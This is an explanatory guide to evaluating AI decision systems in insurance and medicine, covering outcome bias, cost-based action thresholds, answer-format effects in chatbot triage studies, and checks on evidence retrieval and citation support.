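# Evaluating how AI decision systems use evidence, handle uncertainty and record their decisions

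## Why a correct answer does not show a sound decision

A decision system is the whole arrangement that turns a case into an action. At an insurance company, it might consist of a language model, the company's instructions for it, a search tool that fetches the policy and correspondence, a few fixed rules (such as sending every claim above a certain sum to a person) and the staff who check the output. Hospitals, banks and employers use similar systems to sort patients, loan requests and job applications. In US health insurance, KFF's policy brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes growing use of AI to review claims. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI to preapprove several healthcare services. Officials hope to reduce fraud and contain costs. Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors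 and Delays* (2026) reports that doctors and patients complain of red tape.

Evaluators usually start by measuring an AI decision system's accuracy, which is how often it gives the answer that reviewers or later events marked as right. Accuracy is useful, but it does not show on its own whether the system decides well, because a bad decision can produce a right answer and a sound one can turn out badly.

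### The parts of a decision

The evidence for an insurance claim might be the form, some photographs, a medical report and the policy. An AI system uses this evidence to estimate the probability that the claim needs a specialist's review. Two errors are possible. A needless review wastes the specialist's time, and a missed one may lead to a wrong payment or a lawsuit. The system's action is either to refer the claim or to handle it in the ordinary way.

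In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) test a model's probability estimates separately from its choice of action. They ask the model for a probability from the evidence alone, then keep the evidence fixed and change only the stakes and the wording. This distinguishes two faults that look the same in a final answer: the model may shift its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it may choose an action that does not follow from the probability it gave. The two faults need different fixes. If an insurer's system misreads medical reports, the insurer needs to make it read them more accurately. If the system reads them well but refers too few cases, the insurer needs to specify the cost of failing to refer a case.

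Somebody also has to choose the rule that combines the parts. Writing about claims triage in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, Helzner (2026) points out that minimising the worst possible loss and maximising expected utility can lead to different actions on the same facts. The calculations below look for the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible result's cost multiplied by its probability. An organisation may prefer another rule, but it has to name one before anyone can check whether the system follows it.

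### Good decisions with bad outcomes

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed that people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In one experiment, twenty undergraduates rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each student rated the decision twice, well apart in a list of 15 cases, once with the man surviving and once with him dying. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. The experimenters later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but the ratings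 of those seven had also changed with the outcome.

Readers of a medical story may suspect that the physician knew something it doesn't mention, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel. In it, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. People can disagree about whether the gamble was wise, but the result of the spin has no bearing on that question.

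The original study of the bypass case had only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. Some of the increase may be due to showing each participant only one version, since nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

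Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are still informative in some circumstances. If the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that there were warning signs. Over many similar decisions, outcomes also show calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system gives each of 1,000 claims a 5% probability of needing review, and 200 of them turn out to need it, the 5% was too low. A single outcome can't show this. Baron and Hershey quote the decision researcher Edwards, who wrote that "A decision is therefore a bet", so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

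### The action threshold

Once somebody has written down the probability that a claim needs review and the cost of each kind of error, they can calculate which action to take. Let p be that probability, c_FP the cost of a false positive (a needless review) and c_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to review a claim that needs it). A right decision has zero cost, because both costs measure how much worse an action is than the best one for that claim.

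Referring goes wrong only if the claim did not need review, which has probability 1 − p:

expected cost of referring = (1 − p) × c_FP

Not referring goes wrong only if the claim did need it:

expected cost of not referring = p × c_FN

So referring is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and the rule is to refer when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

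The right-hand side is the action threshold, which depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times worse, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose a needless referral has a loss of 1 and a missed referral has a loss of 10. If a claim has a 15% probability of needing review, referring it to a specialist has an expected loss of 0.85 and not referring it has an expected loss of 1.5, so it should be referred. About 85 of every 100 such referrals will prove needless, but the decision to refer is sound in all 100 cases.

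The same rule applies to Spain's national examination for medical residents, on which *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 3), so a candidate should answer whenever the chance of being right is above a quarter.

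The probability at which a decision-maker should act depends on the cost of acting unnecessarily and the cost of failing to act when needed. If either cost is missing, that threshold can't be set. Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with a student who may drop out of college. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the college should step in when the probability of dropping out exceeds 1/11. Without the first figure, even a perfect estimate of the risk doesn't settle what the college should do.

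### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims, of which 100 need a specialist's review, and is choosing between two systems. System A misses 80 of the 100 and refers 20 claims that did not need it. System B misses 20 and needlessly refers 80. Each makes 100 mistakes, so each is 90% accurate. With a miss costing 10 and a needless review costing 1, the totals look like this:

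| Policy | Misses | Needless reviews | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | 90% | 820 |
| System B | 20 | 80 | 90% | 280 |
| Refer nothing | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

A costs almost three times as much as B. The third row shows that an insurer could switch the system off, refer no claims, and still report 90% accuracy. B's advantage depends on whether the specialists can handle the 160 claims it sends them, compared with 40 from A. If they can only handle 100, the insurer has to hire more specialists or accept more misses.

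A single accuracy figure can also make a system look better than it is in other ways. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests language models on whether to pay an insurance claim and how much to pay. Six models got the yes-or-no decision right in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. Accuracy also varied with the kind of claim. One model, Kimi-K2.6, got 87% of the payout decisions right on car claims and 70% on medical ones, so an insurer that handles mostly medical claims would learn little from the model's average.

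### How a right answer can mislead

Most simply, an unsound decision can turn out correct by luck. Suppose a system gives a claim a 30% probability of needing review and does not refer it. If the threshold for referral is 1/11, that is a bad decision, but seven times out of ten the claim will turn out not to need review. If the insurer labels its old claims by what happened to them, those seven enter the test set as correct. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) lists this among the limits of labelled test sets. It also notes that the consequences of a triage decision can take years to appear, expert labels are expensive, and two experts may label the same claim differently.

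A system may also be using a shortcut, usually defined as a rule that succeeds on standard tests but fails in practice. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) credits this definition to Geirhos and colleagues. Suppose most of the insurer's difficult claims came through one regional office, whose forms have their own header. A system that refers claims based on that header will appear to perform very well until the office changes its forms.

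AI models can reach correct answers through crude shortcuts. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested two models on 171 exam questions that come with a clinical image, first with the correct image, then with no image, and then with an image from a different question. Accuracy stayed the same in all three conditions, so the scores did not depend on the image. Both models were fairly small, but *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) reports that leading models of that year also often guessed correctly with the images removed. The questions themselves may give the answer away. *MedQA-MM* (2026) mentions two possible clues, an unusually specific answer option and visible text in the image.

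A system can also score well because its trade-off between errors happens to suit the test. A model that has no instructions about how serious each kind of error is will still refer some claims and not others, so it behaves as though it had weighed one error against the other. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated this implicit weighting for models from three families on emergency triage cases, by comparing the probability each model gave with the action it recommended. All the models were good at ranking cases by urgency, but their default weightings varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. The researchers suspect that an implicit weighting explains much of the poor record of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that missed about half of the clear emergencies in an earlier study.

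An insurer can easily mistake a default that happens to suit its costs for good judgement. On a line of very small claims, a needless review might cost 2 and a miss 1. If systems A and B make the same errors there as before, B now costs 180 and A costs 120, so the system that was better is now worse, though its accuracy hasn't changed. Asking the model about its priorities doesn't help much. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), every model tested had trouble describing the cost trade-off that best explained its own choices.

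### The case for judging by results alone

There is a serious argument that a system's reasons don't matter if careful trials have shown it to be accurate, and more accurate than the alternatives. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Convincing explanations, meanwhile, have done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. Nor can anyone inspect the judgement of an experienced doctor, who may well make up the reasons afterwards. On this view, a hospital that chooses the less accurate system because it can follow the reasoning will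 miss more diagnoses.

Defenders of judging systems by their results have a good reply to a well-known cautionary example. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct as a forecast of who dies under the usual treatment, because hospitals typically sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Using it to decide who can safely go home would be deadly. The defenders conclude that an organisation should test a system on exactly the decision it will make, and use it for nothing else.

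This standard is demanding, but an organisation that can meet it should judge a system mainly by its results, measured in costs because A and B are equally accurate. The standard requires outcomes that are observed, plentiful and stable, and all three are hard to get with insurance claims. When a system does not refer a claim, no specialist looks at it, and the insurer may never find out that it needed review. We know about System A's 80 misses only because the example supplies them. In a real claims department, many would go unnoticed among the files that staff had closed as routine. There may also be too few cases to judge by. A type of claim that makes up 5% of the 1,000 might include five that need review, which is not enough to tell whether a system misses a fifth of such claims or half. Last year's results apply to next year only if the policies, the fraudsters and the model stay much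 the same, and one software update can change the model enough that they no longer apply.

Where these conditions fail, an evaluator needs evidence about how the system decides. Those who defend judging systems by their results are right that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of this. Changing something in the case and seeing whether the decision changes is usually more informative.

### Four properties to test

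Reasoning is suitable when a competent specialist would accept the steps from the evidence to the action. A model can reach a correct answer without it. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had another model compare the four models' reasons with physicians' commentaries, and found that between 13% and 38% of the correct answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. A model can also write an impeccable argument that had nothing to do with its choice, so good written reasoning is not necessarily faithful reasoning. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study protocol, draws this distinction explicitly.

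Uncertainty handling covers the probabilities a system assigns and what it does with them. Of the claims it gives a 15% probability of needing review, do about 15 in 100 really need it? Does it refer those claims, given a referral threshold of 1/11? When a file has too little information to support any estimate, does it ask for more or pass the case to a person?

Evidence use concerns whether the decision depends on what should matter, such as the medical report, and ignores what should not, such as the header on the form. It also includes the simpler check of whether the system accurately reports the content of the policy clause it cites.

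Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a decision from a record of the documents the system had at the time, the version of the model and its instructions, the probability it estimated, the costs in force and the person who approved the result. Without that record, an insurer that receives a complaint about a claim can decide the claim again but cannot find out what went wrong the first time.

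## Defining the decision and the test conditions

Before testing any of these properties, an evaluator needs a written description of the decision. It should state which actions the system may take, what evidence it has when it acts, how much worse one kind of error is than another, who acts on the output, and exactly which version of the system is being tested. If any of these is left unspecified, two people can report different results for what they believe is the same system.

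### What to fix before the test

The permitted actions should match what the system can do in use. If the insurer's system can write to the claimant for a missing receipt, a test that leaves out this option makes it guess where it would normally ask. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT Health on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave it four actions: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. They instructed it to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first.

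The evaluator should give the system only the evidence that was in the file at the time of the decision. The file for a claim from last March may now contain a specialist's report from May and a record of the final payment. If the evaluator leaves those in, the system can find the answer in the file. Experts who judge whether the system should have referred the claim should use the same version of the file as the system.

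Someone also has to set the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed case is than a needless referral, before the results come in. The ratio decided whether System A or System B was cheaper, so anyone who sets it after seeing the error counts can choose which system comes out ahead. The supplier has an interest in the result, so the person accountable for the losses, such as the head of claims, should set the ratio. That person can still get it wrong, because a missed review also harms the claimant, who may wait longer or receive too little. An evaluator should ask whose losses the ratio includes. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that under-triage (recommending less urgent care than the patient needs) is worse than the opposite error, but they give no ratio. Yamin and colleagues later analysed the same cases by cost ratio.

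If a clerk reads each recommendation and can overrule it, the clerk is part of the decision system. If the clerk catches a quarter of System A's 80 misses, the insurer misses 60 claims, and a test of the recommendations alone would overstate the number missed. But a clerk who approves everything unread catches none, so *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for testing AI in companies, requires evaluators to measure how many errors the human reviewers detect. ChatGPT Health gives its advice directly to the public, with no such reviewer. About 40 million people a day were using it within weeks of its launch, according to OpenAI figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

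The configuration is everything other than the case that could change the output. *EnterpriseVal* lists the model and its sampling settings (which control how much its answers vary from run to run), the prompts, the document search and memory, the tools, the safety filters and the human checkpoints. The evaluator keeps all of these fixed during the test, and any later change requires a new test.

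Outsiders who test a consumer product can hold few of the test conditions fixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded what they could. They used the public website between 9 and 11 January 2026, with default settings and a new conversation for every question. They could not choose the model, which they logged as GPT-5 mini with reasoning switched on. OpenAI may have replaced that model by 27 January, when the researchers ran some extra cases.

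### Testing the deployed product

Many evaluators test a model through its API (application programming interface), the connection through which one program queries another, instead of through the product people use. This is much faster than typing questions into a website. But *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains that a health chatbot and its API may answer the same question differently, because the chatbot adds its own instructions and can draw on earlier conversations. Researchers can imitate only some of these features, since companies leave others undocumented. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that a model's API scores are not a reliable guide to how the chatbot will score. Companies also update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes, so even two tests of the same named product may test different systems.

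The insurer faces the same problem within its own system. Its model may read policies well while the search tool fetches last year's policy. The fixed rule that sends large claims to a person may also catch some of the model's misses. The insurer pays for the whole system's errors, so it should test the whole system. Testing the model alone is still useful for tracing faults. If the model refers a claim when given the right policy, but the deployed system doesn't refer it, the fault probably lies in the search tool or the instructions.

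### Building the case set

A random sample of past claims shows how the system handles ordinary work, but it will contain few of the claims that matter most. If one claim in 200 involves a spinal injury that looks minor at first, a sample of 1,000 will have about five. The evaluator should add extreme cases, including trivial claims that no specialist should see. The evaluator should also add ambiguous cases, on which competent specialists disagree.

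Each group needs its own score, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose the system is right on 95% of ordinary claims and 40% of extreme ones. Its average is 67.5% on a test set with equal numbers of both, and about 92% on a real workload in which one claim in 20 is extreme.

Published scores depend on the mix of cases in the same way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, which the models generally recognised better than cases that could wait for a routine appointment or be managed at home. Accuracy would probably be lower in a clinic that sees few emergencies. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, collected 32 real patient cases, each with some feature that doctors expected to defeat pattern matching. The best of seven AI products passed eight of them.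 Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often the products fail with ordinary patients.

The cases also need expert labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, from 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as laboratory results. Three physicians independently assigned each vignette a level of urgency. Their agreement was 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half.

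Accepting two answers reflects real medical uncertainty, but it makes the test easy. "See a doctor within 24–48 hours" was an accepted answer for 28 of the 30 ambiguous vignettes, so a system that always gave that advice would score 93% on them. ChatGPT Health scored 96%. Its preference between the two accepted answers is more informative. When both 24–48 hours and the emergency department were accepted, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time.

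Evaluators can avoid some of this trouble by reporting both strict and lenient scores. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports both for respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level exactly in 77% of its responses and gave an acceptable level in 89%. The definition of a miss matters as much. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest may partly reflect a narrow definition that considered harm. The insurer should write its definition in advance and keep each specialist's original label alongside the agreed one. It can then check whether an apparent error reflects a disagreement among specialists.

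Some faults only appear when the evaluator changes a detail that should make no difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied four: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether the patient repeated somebody else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of transport. Each detail had two settings, and they used every combination (a factorial design), which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of every vignette and 960 questions in all. For each detail, every version can be compared with another that differs only in that detail. Each setting appears in half of the versions, so all 16 help to measure each effect.

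The insurer could do the same with the claimant's name, the regional office's header, the order of the attachments and the tone of the covering letter. It doesn't need an expert label to spot this kind of fault, because if the system refers a claim under one name and not under another, at least one of the two decisions is wrong. The insurer should also run identical copies of some claims to measure how much the system's decisions vary when the input stays the same, and count only changes beyond that variation against it.

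### The ChatGPT Health results

Among the vignettes with a single accepted answer, ChatGPT Health did best on those of intermediate urgency. It was right in 93% of responses for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35% for patients who could stay at home, mostly because it told them to see a doctor unnecessarily. It was right in 48% of responses for emergencies, and in the other 52% (33 of 64) it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

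Those 64 responses came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the study had not really run 960 tests if most of the variations hardly affected the chatbot's answers, and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed. They had also added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. The 52% error rate therefore describes two conditions in which the danger lies in how the illness is progressing, and is a poor estimate of the share of all emergencies that the product would miss.

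In its written explanation of the asthma case, the chatbot called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". With DKA, it named the condition, called it early or mild, and advised waiting, although DKA is an emergency by definition. An evaluator who saw only the chosen letter might conclude that the chatbot had missed the warning signs. The explanations suggest that it noticed them but gave them too little weight, though they don't prove what produced the answers. All five DKA errors occurred in the version with laboratory results, and in several of the explanations the chatbot described normal readings as reassuring.

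Of the four details that Ramaswamy and colleagues varied, only another person's opinion had a clear effect. In some versions the patient added a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the ambiguous cases the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Slightly more than half of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. But 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and in the clear cases the remarks did not increase under-triage. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to exclude one. The results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients between 8 percentage points lower and 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

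According to Pulse, a British publication for doctors, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The study asked the chatbot to reply with a letter from A to D, which patients seldom do.

### How much the answer format matters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, reports tests of five other models on 17 scenarios. The models gave 1,275 answers under constraints like those of the original study, and 850 free-text answers to messages written as a patient might write them. On matched messages, accuracy was 63.6% with the constraints and 70.1% without them.

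In an asthma emergency case, three of the models recommended the emergency department in 0%, 16% and 24% of 25 attempts each when they had to choose a lettered answer. All three recommended it every time when they answered in free text. The other two models, both versions of Claude, were right every time in both formats.

The natural condition changed the model's background instructions as well as the answer format, and language models had written the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction. These limitations weakened what had looked like strong evidence that the original test caused the failures it recorded, which the title of the March version attributed to the format. In October the researchers published a revision in which they gave the original 60 vignettes to six models and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

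| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text now did worse than letters, reversing the earlier result, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores performance.

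Their reading of the answers explains much of the 50%. In every one of these apparent failures, the model had advised seeing a doctor the same day, but the AI judges that converted the free-text answers into letters scored this as "within 24–48 hours". When a patient had symptoms of DKA but no laboratory results, the models typically replied that it looked like DKA and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check. That may be good advice, but it doesn't fit into one category on a four-point scale. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended in this way on something the patient had yet to find out.

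The labels were also open to dispute, despite a kappa of 0.90. The three physicians who set them all co-wrote the original study, and one had compiled the guidelines they used. A clinician who audited a sample of difficult answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma case had to go to the emergency department. On the contested answers, this clinician's view fell within the accepted range less than half the time. Because only one clinician audited the answers, this does not settle who is right.

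In the reply, the researchers queried models through the API and did not test ChatGPT Health. They used only the basic version of each vignette, on which ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency in four, so their 17% should not be compared with the original 52%. The models also gave a new answer in each format, so a difference between formats combines changes in the advice with changes in how the judges scored it. The two papers show that an under-triage rate means little unless readers know the format that produced it, but they do not establish how often the product would misdirect a real patient.

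### Choosing a format and varying it

In other subjects, answer options usually make a test easier. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models got 86.9% of news questions right with answer options and about 70% without. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 12 to 39 percentage points when models had to calculate an answer instead of selecting one. When options are given, a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong ones or work backwards from the choices.

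An evaluator can't subtract a standard correction, however, because the effect differs between models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the 60 triage vignettes to three small open models. Free text raised one model's accuracy by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 10. The third model's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance. The researchers could also tell from a model's internal activity, equally well in both formats, whether the case it was processing was an emergency. That information was weaker when the model chose its letter, which suggests that the format mainly affects the choice of answer and has less effect on the reading of the case.

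Averages can hide much of the effect of question format because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Sharma and colleagues tested seven products on six of their scenarios, asking each as both a multiple-choice and an open question. The two verdicts differed in 16 of the 42 pairs. Ten of these were passes only in the open format, and six only in multiple choice. They ran each version once, so some of the differences may be variation between runs.

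Evaluators should test the system in the format in which it is used, then vary the format to see how much the result depends on it. If the insurer's system fills in a field marked "refer" or "do not refer", the main test should have it fill in that field under its usual instructions. The evaluator then reruns the same claims in other formats. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) varies the format in three ways, by renaming the options, reordering them, and asking about each one separately. The evaluator could also have the system write a short memo, from which a specialist identifies the chosen action.

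The evaluator should count the individual decisions that change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure. If 10 of 1,000 decisions change, about as many as when the system processes identical claims twice, the result will probably hold if the form is redesigned. If 150 change, the accuracy figure applies only to the form that was tested, and the insurer should retest before making even a small change, such as reordering the options.

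A system that converses with its users needs a test with more than one turn. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it scripted answers before scoring its advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test health chatbots intended for South Africa, Kenya and India. Some chatbots correctly identified an emergency but backed away from that assessment later in the conversation. A single-question test would have scored those responses as successes.

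## Testing how the system uses evidence

Suppose a claimant reports a sore back after a car accident. On page 40 of the file, a radiologist's letter mentions a fractured vertebra, which ought to send the claim to a specialist. The insurer's system might never open the letter, or might open it and misreport it. It might quote the letter correctly but decide on other grounds. Or it might take the letter into account but raise its probability that the claim needs a specialist by far too little. An evaluator needs a separate test for each of these faults, because the final decision rarely shows which one occurred.

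### Finding the decisive evidence

A specialist first reads the file and lists the items the decision depends on. Recall is the share of those items that the system found. The specialist should also mark which items are decisive, because a system with 90% recall can still lack a good basis for its decision if it misses a decisive item, such as a radiologist's letter.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to hospital records in *CliniCARE-Bench*. They wrote 25 audit questions with clinicians and applied each to 30 real patients, for a total of 750 cases. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, a system needs every measurement of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) from baseline to the end of the 48 hours. It also needs the patient's dialysis status and the time of the scan, which may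 differ from the time a doctor ordered it. Each question came with a list of three to nine parts of the record to search, four to eleven findings to report, and one to four policy documents that govern the answer.

The study measured searching and reporting separately. A system got credit for searching a part of the record if it looked up the right patient and period, even if it found nothing, because an empty result can be important evidence. The 16 systems searched 69% to 90% of the required parts and reported 60% to 84% of the required findings. Kimi-K2.7-Code searched the most, at 90%, but reported only 77% of the findings. The systems did worse on policy documents. Most of the documents they cited applied to the case, but they cited only 41% to 70% of the documents that applied. An insurer's system with the same weakness might cite the clause that covers back injuries and omit the one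 that excludes accidents at work.

A system can reach the right verdict despite such gaps. Chatrath and colleagues also listed prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. When they gave credit only for correct verdicts reached without a shortcut, accuracy fell by between 4.8 percentage points (GPT-5.5, from 76.1% to 71.3%) and 14.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 72.7% to 57.9%). In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of it. Seven systems said the patient had no infection there, which only the missing test could have shown. Three systems correctly answered that the record did not contain enough information to tell, but they had documented none of the five checks that the clinicians required.

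If the system has missed something, the evaluator should find out whether the search tool or the model caused the error. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 85 questions about two German guidelines on strokes and narrowed neck arteries. For 80% of the wrong answers, the search step had failed to supply the relevant passage. The model had misread adequate material in only 16%. These models are now old, and newer ones probably misread less, but they still can't use passages that the search step fails to supply.

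This test depends on a complete list of evidence, and experts' lists often have gaps. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, the medical database PubMed and Claude each found relevant papers that no other tool did, 31 for PubMed and 21 for Claude. Scoring against a list compiled from only one of them would have counted the other's unique papers as irrelevant. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reduces this problem by scoring tools on the share of relevant articles as well as on overlap with the experts' key references.

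The insurer can have two specialists compile lists separately. If one lists ten items and the other lists eight, with six on both lists, they have found twelve in total. They have probably missed one or two more, since the second specialist found only six of the first one's ten. A specialist should also check anything the system cites that isn't on the list. If the item is relevant, it goes on the list, and the evaluator rescores every system that took the test.

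### Checking sources against claims

Evidence support is whether a cited source contains what the system attributes to it. Evaluators usually report citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany, and citation recall, the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Suppose the system writes a memo with ten factual claims. Eight of them cite one passage each, and six of those passages support the claim. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Neither figure is much use alone, since a system could get perfect precision by citing a source for one safe claim and leaving the other nine uncited.

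The easiest check is whether the cited source exists. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the chatbot's references on orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed and found that 49.34% had fully correct bibliographic details. Systems that work from a fixed set of documents rarely have this problem. In the hospital audits, at least 98.5% of the record numbers each system cited were genuine. But a genuine document may not support the claim, so somebody has to compare the two.

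In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models could support their clinical claims with quotations. They gave the models 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to follow each clinical claim with an exact quotation. Software then split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a checkable claim. The software looked for a quotation attached to each claim and searched for its words in the cited section, allowing small differences in formatting. Finally, a language model read the question, claim and quotation, and judged whether the quotation fully supported, partly supported, did not support or contradicted the claim.

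| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for more quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
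| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 scores 98% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't, so an evaluator has to state which standard applies. Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotations. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation included the aspirin recommendation without the 12th week. The last column shows how many claims had full support once another model had searched the same guideline sections for the missing details. Most of Opus 5's claims had a basis in what it had read, but a doctor could not have known that from the quotations.

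Less often, a claim was stronger than its source or covered more people. An insurer should look for these errors in particular. If the policy says that the company "may" ask for a second medical opinion and the memo says it "must", a lenient checker could well pass the memo, since the topic and most of the words match. Uncertainty can be lost in the same way, as when "possible pneumonia", which justifies another test, becomes "pneumonia", which may justify treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, annotated 9,184 expressions of uncertainty in 1,200 clinical documents and found that three models often preserved fewer than half of them.

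Systems that search the web must also choose suitable sources. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) checked 761,495 citations in ten models' answers to questions from 28 online communities, in fields such as medicine, law and personal finance. The answers distorted the source in 30.6% of citations, and 27.1% of citations were to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source in only 8% of citations but distorted the source in 42.3%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. The two models rank in opposite order on the two measures, so an evaluator needs to measure both. The real rates may be higher, because many forums, which are often poor sources, blocked the software that fetched the cited pages.

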